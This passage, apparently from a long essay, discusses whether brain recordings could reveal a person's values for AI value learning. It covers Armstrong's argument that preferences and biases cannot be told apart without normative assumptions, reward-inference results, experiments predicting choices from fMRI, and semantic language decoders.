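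Alice's behaviour in this one hand fits two possible programs, and reading her program would show which one she runs. One computes a number from the cards and calls if the number is above 0.5. The other computes a number from Bob's behaviour and calls if the number is below 0.5. But a reader of the program relies on variable names like "probability of winning", and neurons have no names attached.

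Without the names, the first version computes a number from the cards and compares it with 0.5. The number could be a sound estimate of Alice's chances, which would mean she wants the money, or an absurdly bad estimate of Bob's, which would mean she wants him to win. Almost everyone would reject the second reading because they sensibly assume that a competent player's estimates are roughly right, but they don't get that assumption from the program.

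### Cake or salad

A smaller example shows how the problem could arise with an actual value signal. Suppose that researchers have a perfect recording of a woman's brain as she chooses between cake and salad. Signal A follows how appealing each option is, and it is 3 for cake and 1 for salad. Signal B follows restraint, the pull against each option, and it is 3 for cake and 0.5 for salad. Her choices follow A − 0.5B:

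cake: 3 − (0.5 × 3) = 1.5

salad: 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

She takes the cake, and the researchers know exactly why. If the weight of 0.5 is how much she cares about restraint, she values the cake. But the weight might be a bias, a tendency to give restraint less influence in the moment than it deserves by her own lights. If the true weight is 1, the sums change:

cake: 3 − (1 × 3) = 0

salad: 1 − (1 × 0.5) = 0.5

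Now she values the salad, and taking the cake was a lapse, though the recording is the same in both cases. With these numbers, the conclusion changes when the true weight passes 0.8. One could also argue that restraint itself is the error, perhaps a fear of food she would be glad to lose. The true weight would then be 0, and the cake would score 3 and the salad 1.

More data would help only if the researchers also made more assumptions. They might find that she regrets the cake an hour later. This is good evidence that her values favor the salad only if the regret expresses those values and isn't left over from a strict upbringing she has rejected. Yudkowsky had to make a similar choice when he ranked Fred's ideal of himself above Fred's hatred.

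An AI could try to avoid labelling anything by letting a model of the person deliberate, as in Christiano's proposal. The answer would be a plain fact about the model, but choosing the conditions for the deliberation would still require a normative assumption.

### Whether "preference" names a part of the brain

One commenter on Armstrong's three levels had a more basic doubt. Looking for the correct label presupposes that there is something in the mechanism for it to fit. Suppose the mechanism contains quantities a, b, c and d, and that

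preferences = f(a, b, c, d),

but that only the onlookers ever compute f. A search of the brain would then turn up the quantities and never the preferences. In the cake example, the brain contains two signals and a weight of 0.5, while "what she values" may be a calculation that other people make about her.

Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but thought they might still be a natural category once carefully defined. Another reader argued that any good predictor would find the category useful. For example, hockey teams change ends after the first period. An observer who knows which goal each team is attacking can describe the change in a sentence, while one who has only recorded the players' movements has to work out the new pattern from scratch. Armstrong replied that humans find preferences easy to pick out because they have a *theory of mind*, the ability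 to attribute beliefs and desires to others, and that an AI without one might categorise things differently. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he wrote that a superintelligent AI with perfect predictions of human behaviour could "still conclude that humans are fully rational" without being wrong.

Artificial neural networks offer a partial test, because researchers can inspect and alter every connection in them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that experiments on small trained networks found many circuits, or parts of a network, that perfectly accounted for the network's behaviour. A single circuit also had several valid interpretations, which attributed different computations to it. The strict causal tests that interpretability researchers use to check their explanations did not rule out the competing ones.

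This goes further than Armstrong, who thought that access to the inside would at least settle the mechanism. The wiring of these networks was known, but there was more than one valid description of what it computes. Larger networks that do many things might leave less room for rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more hopeful in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, and that an explanation's faithfulness to a network is well defined. They also say that the field's success depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

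### How few assumptions might be enough

None of this makes other people's values unknowable. People routinely judge one another's desires and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by people's shared normative assumptions, and they hoped that a small set of these would be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data.

In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, programmers label a few examples for an AI, such as "this effect of an irrelevant number is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". The AI uses these to form rough categories of preference, belief and bias. It can then use the categories to learn from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, which it could previously treat only as more human behaviour to predict. This works if human psychology divides fairly cleanly along the lines the examples suggest.

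In the pessimistic scenario, complete knowledge of a brain would not settle what the person values. Armstrong argues that the effect of an irrelevant number on what someone will pay is formally very similar to a taste, and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. Brains also reuse their parts; moral concern about purity, for instance, draws on some of the machinery of disgust. If preferences and biases are mixed together like this, an AI trained on labelled examples of each will fit those examples but misclassify other cases. Greater intelligence would not fix this, because the problem itself is badly defined.

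The AI might instead copy the human theory of mind, which must exist somewhere in human brains. That would be a good use for brain data, but Armstrong points out that the theory of mind may be entangled with everything else, and finding it would then require the same kind of labels. Nobody has shown which scenario is closer to the truth.

Others have suggested specific assumptions. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* proposes that regret is bad, that lying about values resembles lying about facts, and that what people say should mostly agree with what they do. A commenter on Armstrong's essay proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone may discount the future much more heavily when acting than when judging an action, and the difference could help identify a bias. In the cake example, the woman might approve of choosing the salad. This narrows the possibilities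 but still requires an assumption, since her approval could be the biased part.

Another reply is that an AI could learn people's biases from data. Armstrong held that it could not learn biases and rewards together "without more assumptions". The most direct way around this is to collect behaviour for which the rewards are already known. Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a network on such pairs of behaviour and reward to learn the planner, then used it to infer the rewards behind new behaviour. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, instead train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without learning the planner. They prove that, with enough data, the method makes the best inference the behaviour allows. It scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, and in simulated robot tasks it recovered rewards even from very poor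 demonstrations.

These results do not contradict the theorem, because the known rewards supply information that observation lacks. The guarantee also requires that new behaviour come from the same distribution as the training data. Both conditions are easiest to meet in tasks where an experimenter sets the goal. Nobody has a dataset of human lives labelled with the correct values, and a bias learned from games may not work the same way when someone chooses a career.

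### Formal results from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has mostly made the limits more exact. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what they want. If an observer assumes only that this person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn the person's favourite action in each situation, but in general nothing about how they rank the rest. Under the stronger assumption that the person picks better options more often according to a fixed formula, the largest error in the inferred reward function can be bounded, and the bound depends on how often the person visits each situation. The paper describes the formula as unrealistic for humans, because it requires them to estimate the value of every option perfectly.

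Beliefs are also hard to recover. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly determines an agent's *world model*, its internal picture of how its surroundings work. The paper therefore derives the range of actions an agent might take in unfamiliar conditions.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes a way to act when the data leave several reward functions equally plausible. The AI picks the option whose lowest score across those functions is highest. With true weights of 0.5 and 1 for restraint, the cake scores 0 at worst and the salad 0.5, so this rule picks the salad. A related rule minimises the largest possible loss from choosing wrongly. It picks the cake, because wrongly serving cake loses 0.5 and wrongly serving salad loses 0.75. Either rule is useful only after someone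 has excluded the reversed and empty reward functions.

### Thoughts that depend on the world outside

Some philosophers also doubt that brain data could be enough, for reasons that don't involve planners or reward functions. *Externalism* is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker's head. Rainey, in *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content*, uses it to question whether brain recordings alone can identify anyone's thoughts.

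One of his examples adapts an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In it, a planet is just like Earth, except that what people there call "gold" has a different chemical structure. Someone moved there overnight would notice nothing, and their brain would be unchanged, but some of their beliefs about their ring would now be false. Another example, from Tyler Burge, concerns language. Donald believes that he has gout and not arthritis. He is wrong, because gout is a kind of arthritis. If his community used "arthritis" for every inflammation of the joints except gout, he would be right, even though his brain would be the same.

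The same is true of wishes. If Donald wanted to leave his money to arthritis research, his wish would cover research on gout in one community and exclude it in the other. Rainey also draws on Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that a notebook can become part of a person's memory if they rely on it enough. A list of promises in such a notebook might be part of someone's values, and a brain scan would not detect it.

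Rainey does not claim to have proved externalism, and philosophers still dispute it. Even if it is true, it counts only against using brain data alone. An AI could also study the person's surroundings, language and notebooks, which is why Ku's design includes a model of the world in its input. With this added information, the AI would learn what the woman's thoughts of cake are about, but not how much weight her restraint deserves.

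### From neural facts to moral conclusions

*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) examines an attempt to draw moral conclusions from brain scans. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people as they considered moral dilemmas. In one, a driver can turn a runaway trolley away from five workmen and towards one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept turning the trolley but reject pushing the stranger. Dilemmas like the footbridge one produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, while those like the driver's produced more in areas associated with reasoning. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer concluded that people should distrust the intuition against pushing.

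Berker doubted the data. People who approved of harming someone at close quarters had seemed to take longer to answer, 6.8 seconds on average against 5.0, as if they were overcoming an emotion. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed cases with obvious answers, such as whether to push an unpleasant boss off a building. But his main objection would apply even to perfect data. Concluding that a judgment is unreliable because it comes from emotion requires assuming that emotion is a bad guide to morality, which is the point in dispute. The better version of the argument is that the intuition responds to whether the harm is up close and personal, which is morally irrelevant. That argument depends on a moral judgment about what is relevant, and it would be just as strong without any brain scans.

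Berker allows neuroscience an indirect role. If a brain area active during a moral judgment is known to distinguish intended from accidental acts, researchers have a hint about what the judgment responds to. He compares this hint to a friend's suggestion to try a certain theorem in a proof. The suggestion may be very useful, but it is not part of the proof.

He was writing about what is right, whereas an AI would read a brain to find out what one person values, which sounds like an ordinary fact about that person. His argument therefore applies directly only to the decision about which facts about a person count as their values. Finding that the woman's restraint comes from an area associated with reasoning, and her appetite from one associated with emotion, would not show that she values the salad. Brain data might settle what she values for someone who had already accepted a definition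 of values, such as Sotala's, but they would need other reasons for choosing that definition.

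## Experiments that predict choices from brain activity

Neuroscientists record a person's brain activity while the person looks at a snack, a CD or a sum of money, and try to predict from the recording what the person will choose. This is a narrower goal than inferring the person's values, because it concerns what Yudkowsky calls a decision rather than a volition. The experiments still bear on the larger proposal, since a brain-state readout that couldn't show which of two snacks someone will take this afternoon would be a poor starting point for working out what they would want after years of reflection.

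The search for value signals began the other way round. Researchers knew what a person would pay for something, or how much money was at stake, and looked for places in the brain whose activity followed that number:

brain activity = β × behaviour + error

*Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) summarises meta-analyses of more than 200 datasets from this research. Activity in two areas correlates with every established economic measure of how much people value things such as snacks, lotteries, charitable donations and political options. These areas are the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead.

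To predict choices, researchers turn the equation round:

probability of choosing an option = β × brain activity + error

This makes measurement noise much more damaging. In the first equation, noise makes the estimate of β less precise but doesn't shift it. In the second, the noise is in the predictor, so it pulls the estimate towards zero and can make a brain area that strongly influences choices look as if it hardly matters.

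### Twenty items, 190 pairs

Levy and colleagues (2011) ran an early and much-cited test, which Webb and others from the same group later reanalysed. Twelve people in an fMRI scanner looked at 20 consumer items, one at a time, over about an hour. Afterwards they chose between the items in all 190 possible pairs, twice. The researchers ranked the items by the brain activity each had produced and predicted that the person would choose the higher-ranked item in each pair. These predictions were correct 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and 83 percent of the time for the pairs furthest apart in the ranking.

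Participants reversed their choice in only 9.3 percent of the repeated pairs, so a person's first answer predicted the second 90.7 percent of the time, far more accurately than an hour of brain scanning did.

Webb and colleagues reanalyzed the same scans, replacing the ranking with the size of the difference in activity between two items, since a larger difference should indicate a more reliable preference. As expected, the larger the difference, the more likely people were to choose the item with more activity, and the less often they changed their minds. With a correction for measurement error, the model predicted 57.9 percent of choices.

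They also tested a model that used no brain data, only each item's price and average Amazon star rating. It predicted about 65 percent of choices correctly, even though neither number contains information about the person choosing. Adding the brain data raised this to about 70 percent, so the scans held some information about individual taste that the public figures lacked. Price and ratings alone still predicted choices better than the scans alone.

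Other laboratories did slightly better. Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, used all the voxels, the small cubes into which fMRI divides the brain, instead of picking two brain areas in advance. Their statistical method penalised using too many voxels. According to Webb and colleagues, it correctly predicted about 61 percent of the choices held out of the fitting. Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012), in *Appearance Matters*, predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2 percent accuracy. One of the two brain areas that made this possible processes vision, so the decoder may have relied partly on the packages' appearance. Tusche and colleagues (2010) reached more than 75 percent in one choice task, the highest of the early figures that Webb's group lists.

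### A scanner that keeps people honest

A more inventive use of value signals does not require them to be strong. Everyone in a block of flats benefits from a security guard whether or not they help to pay, so each resident has a reason to understate what the guard is worth to them. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and they have proved that no set of rules that relies only on people's reports can do four things at once: provide the shared good exactly when it is worth its cost, make honesty most profitable for everyone, raise the full cost from the group, and ensure that nobody expects to lose by taking part.

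Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, got around the proof by adding a second source of information. Ten people each made 50 decisions in an fMRI scanner. Each decision began with a screen showing how much an abstract public good was worth to the participant that time, either low ($0 to $2) or high ($8 to $10). A decoder guessed which it was from the brain's response to the screen. The participant then reported a low or high value, and paid a higher tax if the report and the guess disagreed. The researchers told participants that the decoder had been right 60 percent of the time in an earlier trial with 14 people.

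People with high values reported them truthfully 99.5 percent of the time, and people with low values did so 96.5 percent of the time. The groups obtained 93 percent of the greatest possible benefit, compared with a theoretical 23 percent under the best rules that use no brain data.

The decoder was right only 56 percent of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, so this experiment alone can hardly rule out that it performed at chance. The low accuracy did not affect people's honesty, because they received no feedback until the end and believed the accuracy was about 64 percent. In theory, honesty is in everyone's interest once accuracy passes 55 percent. The promise that nobody should expect to lose by taking part holds only above 60 percent, which the decoder did not reach in the main experiment.

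The researchers also assigned the values to participants, so the decoder only had to detect whether somebody had just read a large number or a small one. Krajbich and colleagues presented the result as a demonstration in a simple setting, and thought that other signals, such as pupil size, might also work. In Caltech's announcement of the experiment, Antonio Rangel, who worked on it, went further. He imagined a government scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway, instead of holding a vote on whether to fund it. That would require decoding values people already have, which is harder than decoding assigned ones.

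Nearly all the information about values in the experiment came from what the participants reported. The results suggest a modest role for brain data, as a check that makes people's statements more trustworthy.

### Whether brain data beat asking

Claims that brain scans predict choices better than questions do come mostly from *neuroforecasting*, which uses the brain activity of a few volunteers to forecast a large market's behavior. Researchers have applied it to areas such as music sales, online articles and box-office returns. In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) studied why it works. They used two earlier experiments in which 37 people in a scanner had decided whether to back crowdfunding projects and 40 had decided whether to watch videos. They then recorded the choices of larger groups recruited online, with 2,956 people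 for the projects and 992 for the videos.

Activity in the volunteers' nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, significantly forecast which projects and videos the online groups would prefer, but the volunteers' choices did not. For the projects, the volunteers' choices explained 10 percent of the variation in popularity, and a model based on brain activity explained 25 percent. For the videos, the figures were 0.5 and 22 percent.

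The gap between brain activity and choices as predictors depended partly on how closely the online group resembled the volunteers. For the quarter of the crowdfunding group most like the volunteers in age, income and other characteristics, the volunteers' choices forecast nearly as well as their brain activity (19 percent against 21). For the quarter least like the volunteers, only brain activity was still predictive.

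Genevsky and colleagues explain this by splitting the value of an option o to a person i into two parts:

U(i, o) = V(shared, o) + V(individual, i, o)

The nucleus accumbens responds early and mostly reflects an initial emotional reaction that people share. The medial prefrontal cortex responds later and adds personal considerations, such as memories and circumstances. Consistent with this account, volunteers' responses to the same projects and videos were correlated in the nucleus accumbens (0.44 and 0.41), but not significantly so in the medial prefrontal cortex (0.27 and 0.20). Medial prefrontal activity predicted each volunteer's own choices but did not help forecast the crowd's.

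The signal that forecasts best is the one that distinguishes least between people, which is the opposite of what is needed to learn what one particular person values. Also, "asking" in these comparisons means asking other people. The brain data beat the answers of 37 other people, but somebody who wants to know what one of the 2,956 would fund can ask that person directly, as the researchers did to check their forecasts.

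INSEAD Knowledge's *When brain scans beat surveys and when they don't* describes a similar pattern in the marketing of new products. Brain scans improved market forecasts by about 18 percent over a model that used market data alone, and the advantage was greatest for products that consumers considered truly innovative. People reported their intentions accurately for familiar products but unreliably for products unlike any they knew. This is the most encouraging result for extrapolating values, which also concerns situations a person has never faced. But the scans were again used to forecast a market, and an early emotional reaction to a new gadget is not the same as a considered view of it.

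Brain data has been less successful in tests on individuals. For *Machines learn neuromarketing*, researchers recorded people's EEG while they watched commercials for six food products, gave them a questionnaire, and then had them choose between the products. They added the EEG to improve on the questionnaire's predictions, and the two together were 68.5 percent accurate.

Electrodes inside the brain pick up much stronger signals of a coming choice. *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* (2025) reports recordings from 193 neurons as people chose between money now and money later. Just before the decision, activity predicted the choice in 48 of 50 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, 51 of 68 in the amygdala and 51 of 75 in the hippocampus. These figures are counts of neurons that carried a detectable signal, not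 measures of how often a prediction was right. Most of the neurons that tracked the choice or its difficulty tracked both, so a rise in one cell's activity could mean that the person would take the money now or that the decision was hard. The electrodes also recorded a decision already under way, moments before the participant indicated the choice.

### How much information a reading contains

Accuracy figures make weak decoders look better than they are, because 60 percent sounds like more than half of the way to certainty. Information theory gives a fairer scale. Suppose that a person is equally likely to prefer either of two options, and that a decoder is right with probability p whichever one it is. Each reading then provides

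I = 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

One bit is what a truthful answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides. H(p) is the doubt that remains after the reading. At 60 percent accuracy H is 0.97, so the reading removes only 0.03 bits of doubt. At 75 percent it removes 0.19 bits and at 90 percent 0.53. Treating the choices in the experiments above as evenly balanced gives these results:

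| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Bits per reading | Readings per bit, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues, brain activity ranked by item | 55.7% | 0.009 | 107 |
| Krajbich and colleagues, main experiment | 56% | 0.010 | 97 |
| Smith and colleagues | 61% | 0.035 | 29 |
| Van der Laan and colleagues, best result | 61.2% | 0.037 | 28 |
| *Machines learn neuromarketing*, EEG with questionnaire | 68.5% | 0.10 | 10 |
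| The person's own earlier answer, from the data of Levy and colleagues | 90.7% | 0.55 | 2 |

The last column is a minimum. At 60 percent accuracy, it takes more than 34 independent readings to add up to one bit, and even those would leave some doubt because the information they provide partly overlaps. A researcher taking a majority vote among readings would need about 65 of them to be 95 percent sure of a single preference, which one truthful answer from the person would settle.

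Independent readings are also hard to get. The 190 predictions for each of Levy's participants all came from the same 20 measurements, so one bad measurement affected 19 predictions. But some predictions were more accurate than the average. When two items were far apart in the brain ranking, predictions were 83 percent accurate, which gives 0.34 bits of information per choice. If a decoder indicated how sure it was, an AI could rely on those predictions and ignore the rest.

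The comparison assumes that the person knows the answer and gives it truthfully. A brain reading is most useful when one of these assumptions fails, as with Krajbich's free riders, who had a reason to lie, or shoppers who cannot judge an unfamiliar product. Neither a brain reading nor a person's answer directly reveals volition, as Fred's sincere request for box A showed.

### Moral and political attitudes

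Preferences for snacks and CDs are far from what people usually mean by values. Research on moral judgment comes closer, but it mostly explains what people in general do. In the best-known example, researchers scanned people's brains as they considered runaway trolleys, and Greene and Singer drew moral conclusions from the scans. *There and Up Again* (Del Pinal and Nathan, 2013) reconstructs what the scans could test.

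At least two explanations could account for why most people would divert the trolley but not push the stranger. People may follow a rule against using someone directly as a means, or the thought of pushing someone may set off fear or disgust, which stops them from counting lives. Both explanations predict the same answers, so no questionnaire about these two cases can separate them, but they predict different brain activity. When people think about pushing, areas that handle abstract rules should be more active if the first explanation is right, and areas involved in negative emotion should be more active if the second is. The scans supported the second explanation. Other evidence also supported it, since volunteers were more willing to push after researchers had put them in a good mood, and so were patients whose brain damage had dulled their emotions.

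Del Pinal and Nathan conclude that brain imaging seldom confirms or refines a claim about what people decide, but can help choose between explanations of why they decide it. The scanning studies compared two kinds of dilemma, and the patient studies compared groups of people. Neither predicts whether a particular person would push the stranger, and asking that person is still the quickest way to find out.

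The political evidence has the same limitation. *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness* studied viewers of propaganda videos made by the Islamic State group. The researchers measured how closely the viewers' brain activity rose and fell together in reward areas and areas people use to think about other minds, and related this to how persuasive the videos were. The result describes a video and its audience, and does not reveal whether any one viewer sympathises with the group. The same paper cites earlier work in which reward areas responded more strongly to political candidates whom people preferred. This comes nearer to reading an individual's attitude, but a decoder could still be wrong about many individual voters despite a real average difference between liked and disliked candidates.

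Predictions of political commitments are also harder to test than predictions of snack choices. In a snack experiment, the participant's next choice shows whether the decoder was right. With political attitudes, researchers usually have to compare the decoder's output with what people say about themselves, and if the two differ, the experiment can't show which is wrong.

### Whether the brain contains values at all

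All of this work assumes that the brain represents value. The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv have argued that the brain may not store economic values. If they are right, "value" is a quantity that researchers use to summarise behaviour rather than one the brain computes.

A correlation between brain activity and value is not strong evidence that the brain assigns values to options. People tend to look longer at things they like, become more alert and get ready to reach for them, so activity related to any of these would also correlate with value. A brain could also choose without assigning a number to each option. A shopper might compare two cereals by price, then by sugar, and stop at the first clear difference. An economist could still reproduce the shopper's choices by assigning a number to each cereal.

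The milkshake experiment in *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* was a more demanding test. Participants chose between bundles that each contained varying amounts of two milkshakes, and the researchers used these choices to work out each person's *indifference curves*. A person values all the bundles on one curve equally, for instance a lot of the first shake with a little of the second, or the reverse. If a brain area tracks value as a single quantity, its activity should stay the same along a curve, however much the mixture changes, and differ between curves.

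Activity in the ventral striatum, midbrain and orbitofrontal cortex behaved this way. Activity that followed only the amount of one milkshake would have failed the test, so the result is good evidence that the brain combines different goods on a common scale. It doesn't entirely rule out alertness as an explanation, since alertness might also stay level along an indifference curve. When participants expressed the same preferences by bidding money for the milkshakes rather than choosing between them, the related activity appeared instead in the dorsal striatum and the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex.

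The dispute matters more to some proposals than to others. A decoder needs only a dependable correlation, so it can predict choices even if Hayden and Niv are right. Christiano's proposal does not depend on finding values in the brain data. But Sotala's definition of human values refers to the brain's value function, so if the brain has no such function, the definition refers to nothing.

### Wanting and liking

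Even a reliable value signal may track something other than a person's values. Sotala uses the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's distinction between liking and wanting, and addiction shows why it matters for decoders. Someone may crave a drug and also wish to be rid of the craving. A decoder trained to predict what this person will do next would probably learn to track the craving.

Scanners can separate two stages that roughly correspond to these. In *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, some pictures of food signaled that participants would soon receive real juice, while other, visually similar food pictures were followed by nothing. The nucleus accumbens responded selectively to the pictures that signaled juice, and more strongly than to erotic or gruesome images. Its activity dominated while people waited for the juice, and activity in the lower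 medial prefrontal cortex dominated afterwards.

The experiment leaves Berridge's distinction mostly untested in people, because waiting for juice one enjoys is not the same as craving something one doesn't enjoy. But it helps interpret the forecasting results, because the nucleus accumbens, which responded to the promise of a reward, was also the area that best forecast which videos an online crowd would choose to watch. An AI guided by this signal would be good at finding things people click on, but they might not be glad afterwards. Under Sotala's tentative choice of liking over wanting, the AI would look elsewhere in the brain to predict whether they would be glad.

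### Preferences that depend on the question

Some preferences seem to form when someone asks about them. A standard example is the *endowment effect*. Del Pinal and Nathan recount that decades of research have found that people prefer goods they own to similar goods they don't own, even when chance decided who got what. In a well-known experiment on this effect, Kahneman and colleagues gave some participants a coffee mug with a university logo and made them sellers. Under the usual theory of rational choice, ownership should make no difference.

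Suppose researchers scan a woman's brain before and after giving her such a mug, and the value signal goes up. Both readings can be accurate. An AI estimating what the mug is worth to her has to decide whether the increase is an error, since she got the mug by luck, or whether attachment to her own things is one of her values. Scans might help explain the effect, as they did with the trolley cases, perhaps by showing that owners ask for more because parting with the mug is painful. Someone would still have to decide whether that pain should count, and that decision is another of Armstrong's normative assumptions.

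Less dramatic changes of mind raise a related problem. Levy's participants reversed about one choice in eleven without anyone giving them a mug, and Webb and colleagues describe two ways in which economists model this. In one, each item i has a stable core value v, and a random disturbance ε enters when the person perceives or compares the items:

u(i) = v(i) + ε(i)

The person chooses the item with the highest u, and makes most mistakes when choosing between items with similar core values. In the other model, which has no core value, the person's preferences are complete and consistent on every occasion but vary from one occasion to the next.

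How an AI should interpret brain recordings depends on which model is right. If the person has a stable core of preferences, v, each further recording brings the average closer to v, and the AI can ignore the reversals as errors. If there is no stable core, more recordings describe the range of the person's preferences more exactly, but the average may not match any set of preferences the person ever has.

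The evidence is mixed. In Levy's data, people reversed their choices less often when two items produced very different brain activity, as the first model predicts. But Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked people about the same lotteries repeatedly and found no significant link between reversals and the estimated difference in value. The physiology is consistent with both models. Noise affects every stage of perception, which would make preferences fluctuate. It also affects the circuits that compare options and start a movement, which would make choices vary even if values were stable.

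### Noise, and differences between people

The most obvious limit on these experiments is the quality of the measurements. Levy's participants faced each pair twice, so Webb and colleagues could estimate how much of the variance came from measurement error and how much from real randomness in the choices. Measurement error accounted for more than 95 percent of the variance in their model, with a standard deviation about 4.7 times that of the randomness in the choices. They warn that the method probably overstates the error somewhat, but correcting for measurement error made the estimated link between brain activity and choice about five times stronger. The brain areas may therefore play a substantial part in choosing even though their measured activity predicts choices poorly.

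If the error were purely random, averaging could reduce it to the level of the person's own wavering, but this would take about 4.7², or 22, times as many measurements. A one-hour session covering 20 household items would become 22 hours. Some of the error would still remain. Part of it comes from condensing some 250,000 time series into a single one for the chosen brain area, and more measurements do not correct a poor choice of area. Another part arises because people may have felt differently about an item in the scanner than when they later chose.

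Results for individual participants were less consistent than the group average. In the medial prefrontal cortex, the link between activity and choice was statistically significant in six of the 12 people. In the striatum, it was in the expected direction for nine of 11 people but significant in only two. One likely reason is that the same neural activity changes blood flow by different amounts in different people. Each person's data therefore needs its own calibration, and 380 choices each were too few to do this well.

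This is a problem for any scheme that, like Ku's, combines many people's values. If a park produces twice as strong a signal in one resident as in another, the first resident does not necessarily care twice as much, because the difference may come from their blood vessels.

Genevsky and colleagues found that 20 to 25 volunteers were enough to forecast a crowd's choices, because averaging across brains cancels much of the noise. That averaging also removes what is peculiar to each person, so researchers who want to learn about one person have to average over time instead. The picture-decoding results of Banville and colleagues suggest that this can work. Long recordings of single people are the obvious next step for value signals too. They would reduce the noise but take weeks or months to collect, and the person's preferences may change during that time.

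## Experiments that decode thoughts and inner speech

A transcript of Fred's thoughts might reveal that he hates Steve, or that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A value signal can be used to rank snacks, but it would not reveal either of these. Several laboratories have built decoders that turn brain recordings into sentences, descriptions or pictures. So far these work much better on what a person is hearing, seeing, typing or deliberately imagining than on unprompted thoughts.

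### How a language decoder works

In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin produced continuous text from fMRI scans. Each fMRI image mixes the brain's responses to many words, so their program guesses some words, predicts the brain activity those words would cause, and compares the prediction with the scan.

The predictions require a lot of data from each person. Three volunteers each spent about 16 hours in the scanner listening to podcasts and radio shows such as *The Moth Radio Hour*. An early language model, GPT-1, converted the words they heard into lists of numbers, and the researchers used these to fit an *encoding model* of each volunteer's brain. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, describe this kind of model as a linear regression for each voxel:

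predicted activity = W × (numbers representing the words)

W is a set of weights fitted to one person. As Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* explains, the program decodes a new scan by first having GPT-1 propose likely next words, so it doesn't have to check every word in English. The encoding model then predicts the brain's response to each candidate. The program keeps the sequences whose predicted responses best match the scan and continues extending them this way until the end of the story. GPT-1 keeps the text fluent, and the scan is supposed to determine what the text is about.

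When a volunteer heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people's thoughts using brain scans* gives a word-for-word error rate of 92 to 94 percent, but that rate counts correct paraphrases as errors. The decoder's output matched the meaning of a story better than chance at 72 to 82 percent of the points in it. This is a weak test, because a passage can beat chance and still get most of its details wrong.

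The decoder could not recover names of people and places, and it was unreliable with pronouns, as the driving example shows. "It doesn't know who is doing what to whom," Huth said. Confusing who does what would be a serious error for anyone trying to learn a person's values. If Fred feared that Steve would kill him, such a decoder's output might suggest that Fred wanted to kill Steve.

The decoder also worked, less accurately, when volunteers silently told themselves a one-minute story they had rehearsed, and when they watched animated films without sound. Huth concluded from the film results that the decoder was picking up something "deeper than language".

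### Tests on untrained and unwilling people

The team also checked whether the decoder could be used on people against their will. A decoder trained on one volunteer performed poorly on another's scans. Volunteers could defeat their own decoder by doing arithmetic, thinking about animals or telling themselves a different story while the recording played. Huth said that the decoder then "just kind of fell apart entirely". When two stories played at once, the decoder recovered the one the volunteer was paying attention to, according to Scimex's *Mind-reading device can tell the story you're imagining*.

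These results were reassuring in 2023, but they came from three people who knew what the researchers were testing. Blocking a decoder by doing mental arithmetic also takes constant effort, and someone who doesn't know that a decoder is running has no reason to try. According to the technology site The Decoder, the researchers warned that later systems might not need cooperation and that somebody could deliberately misinterpret inaccurate output.

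Tang and Huth have since reduced the need for many hours of data from each person by transferring a decoder to a new person through *functional alignment*. The new person and a reference volunteer hear the same story or watch the same film, and a linear model learns to predict the reference brain's activity from the new person's. The program can then use any later scan of the new person to estimate how the reference brain would have responded, and run the reference volunteer's decoder on that estimate.

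Huth and Tang tested decoder transfer on three people, each time using the other two as references. A decoder trained on ten hours of a person's own data scored 15.3 standard deviations above chance. A transferred decoder scored 9.2 after 70 minutes of stories and 8.3 after 70 minutes of silent films, both more than half the ten-hour score. *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Huth and Tang, 2025) is the journal version.

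The silent-film result matters for consent because someone who agrees to watch cartoons in a scanner may not realise that this is enough to decode stories they hear later. The method reduces the cooperation a decoder needs, but the person still has to lie in the scanner and follow the film. The result is not evidence that resisting the decoder has become harder.

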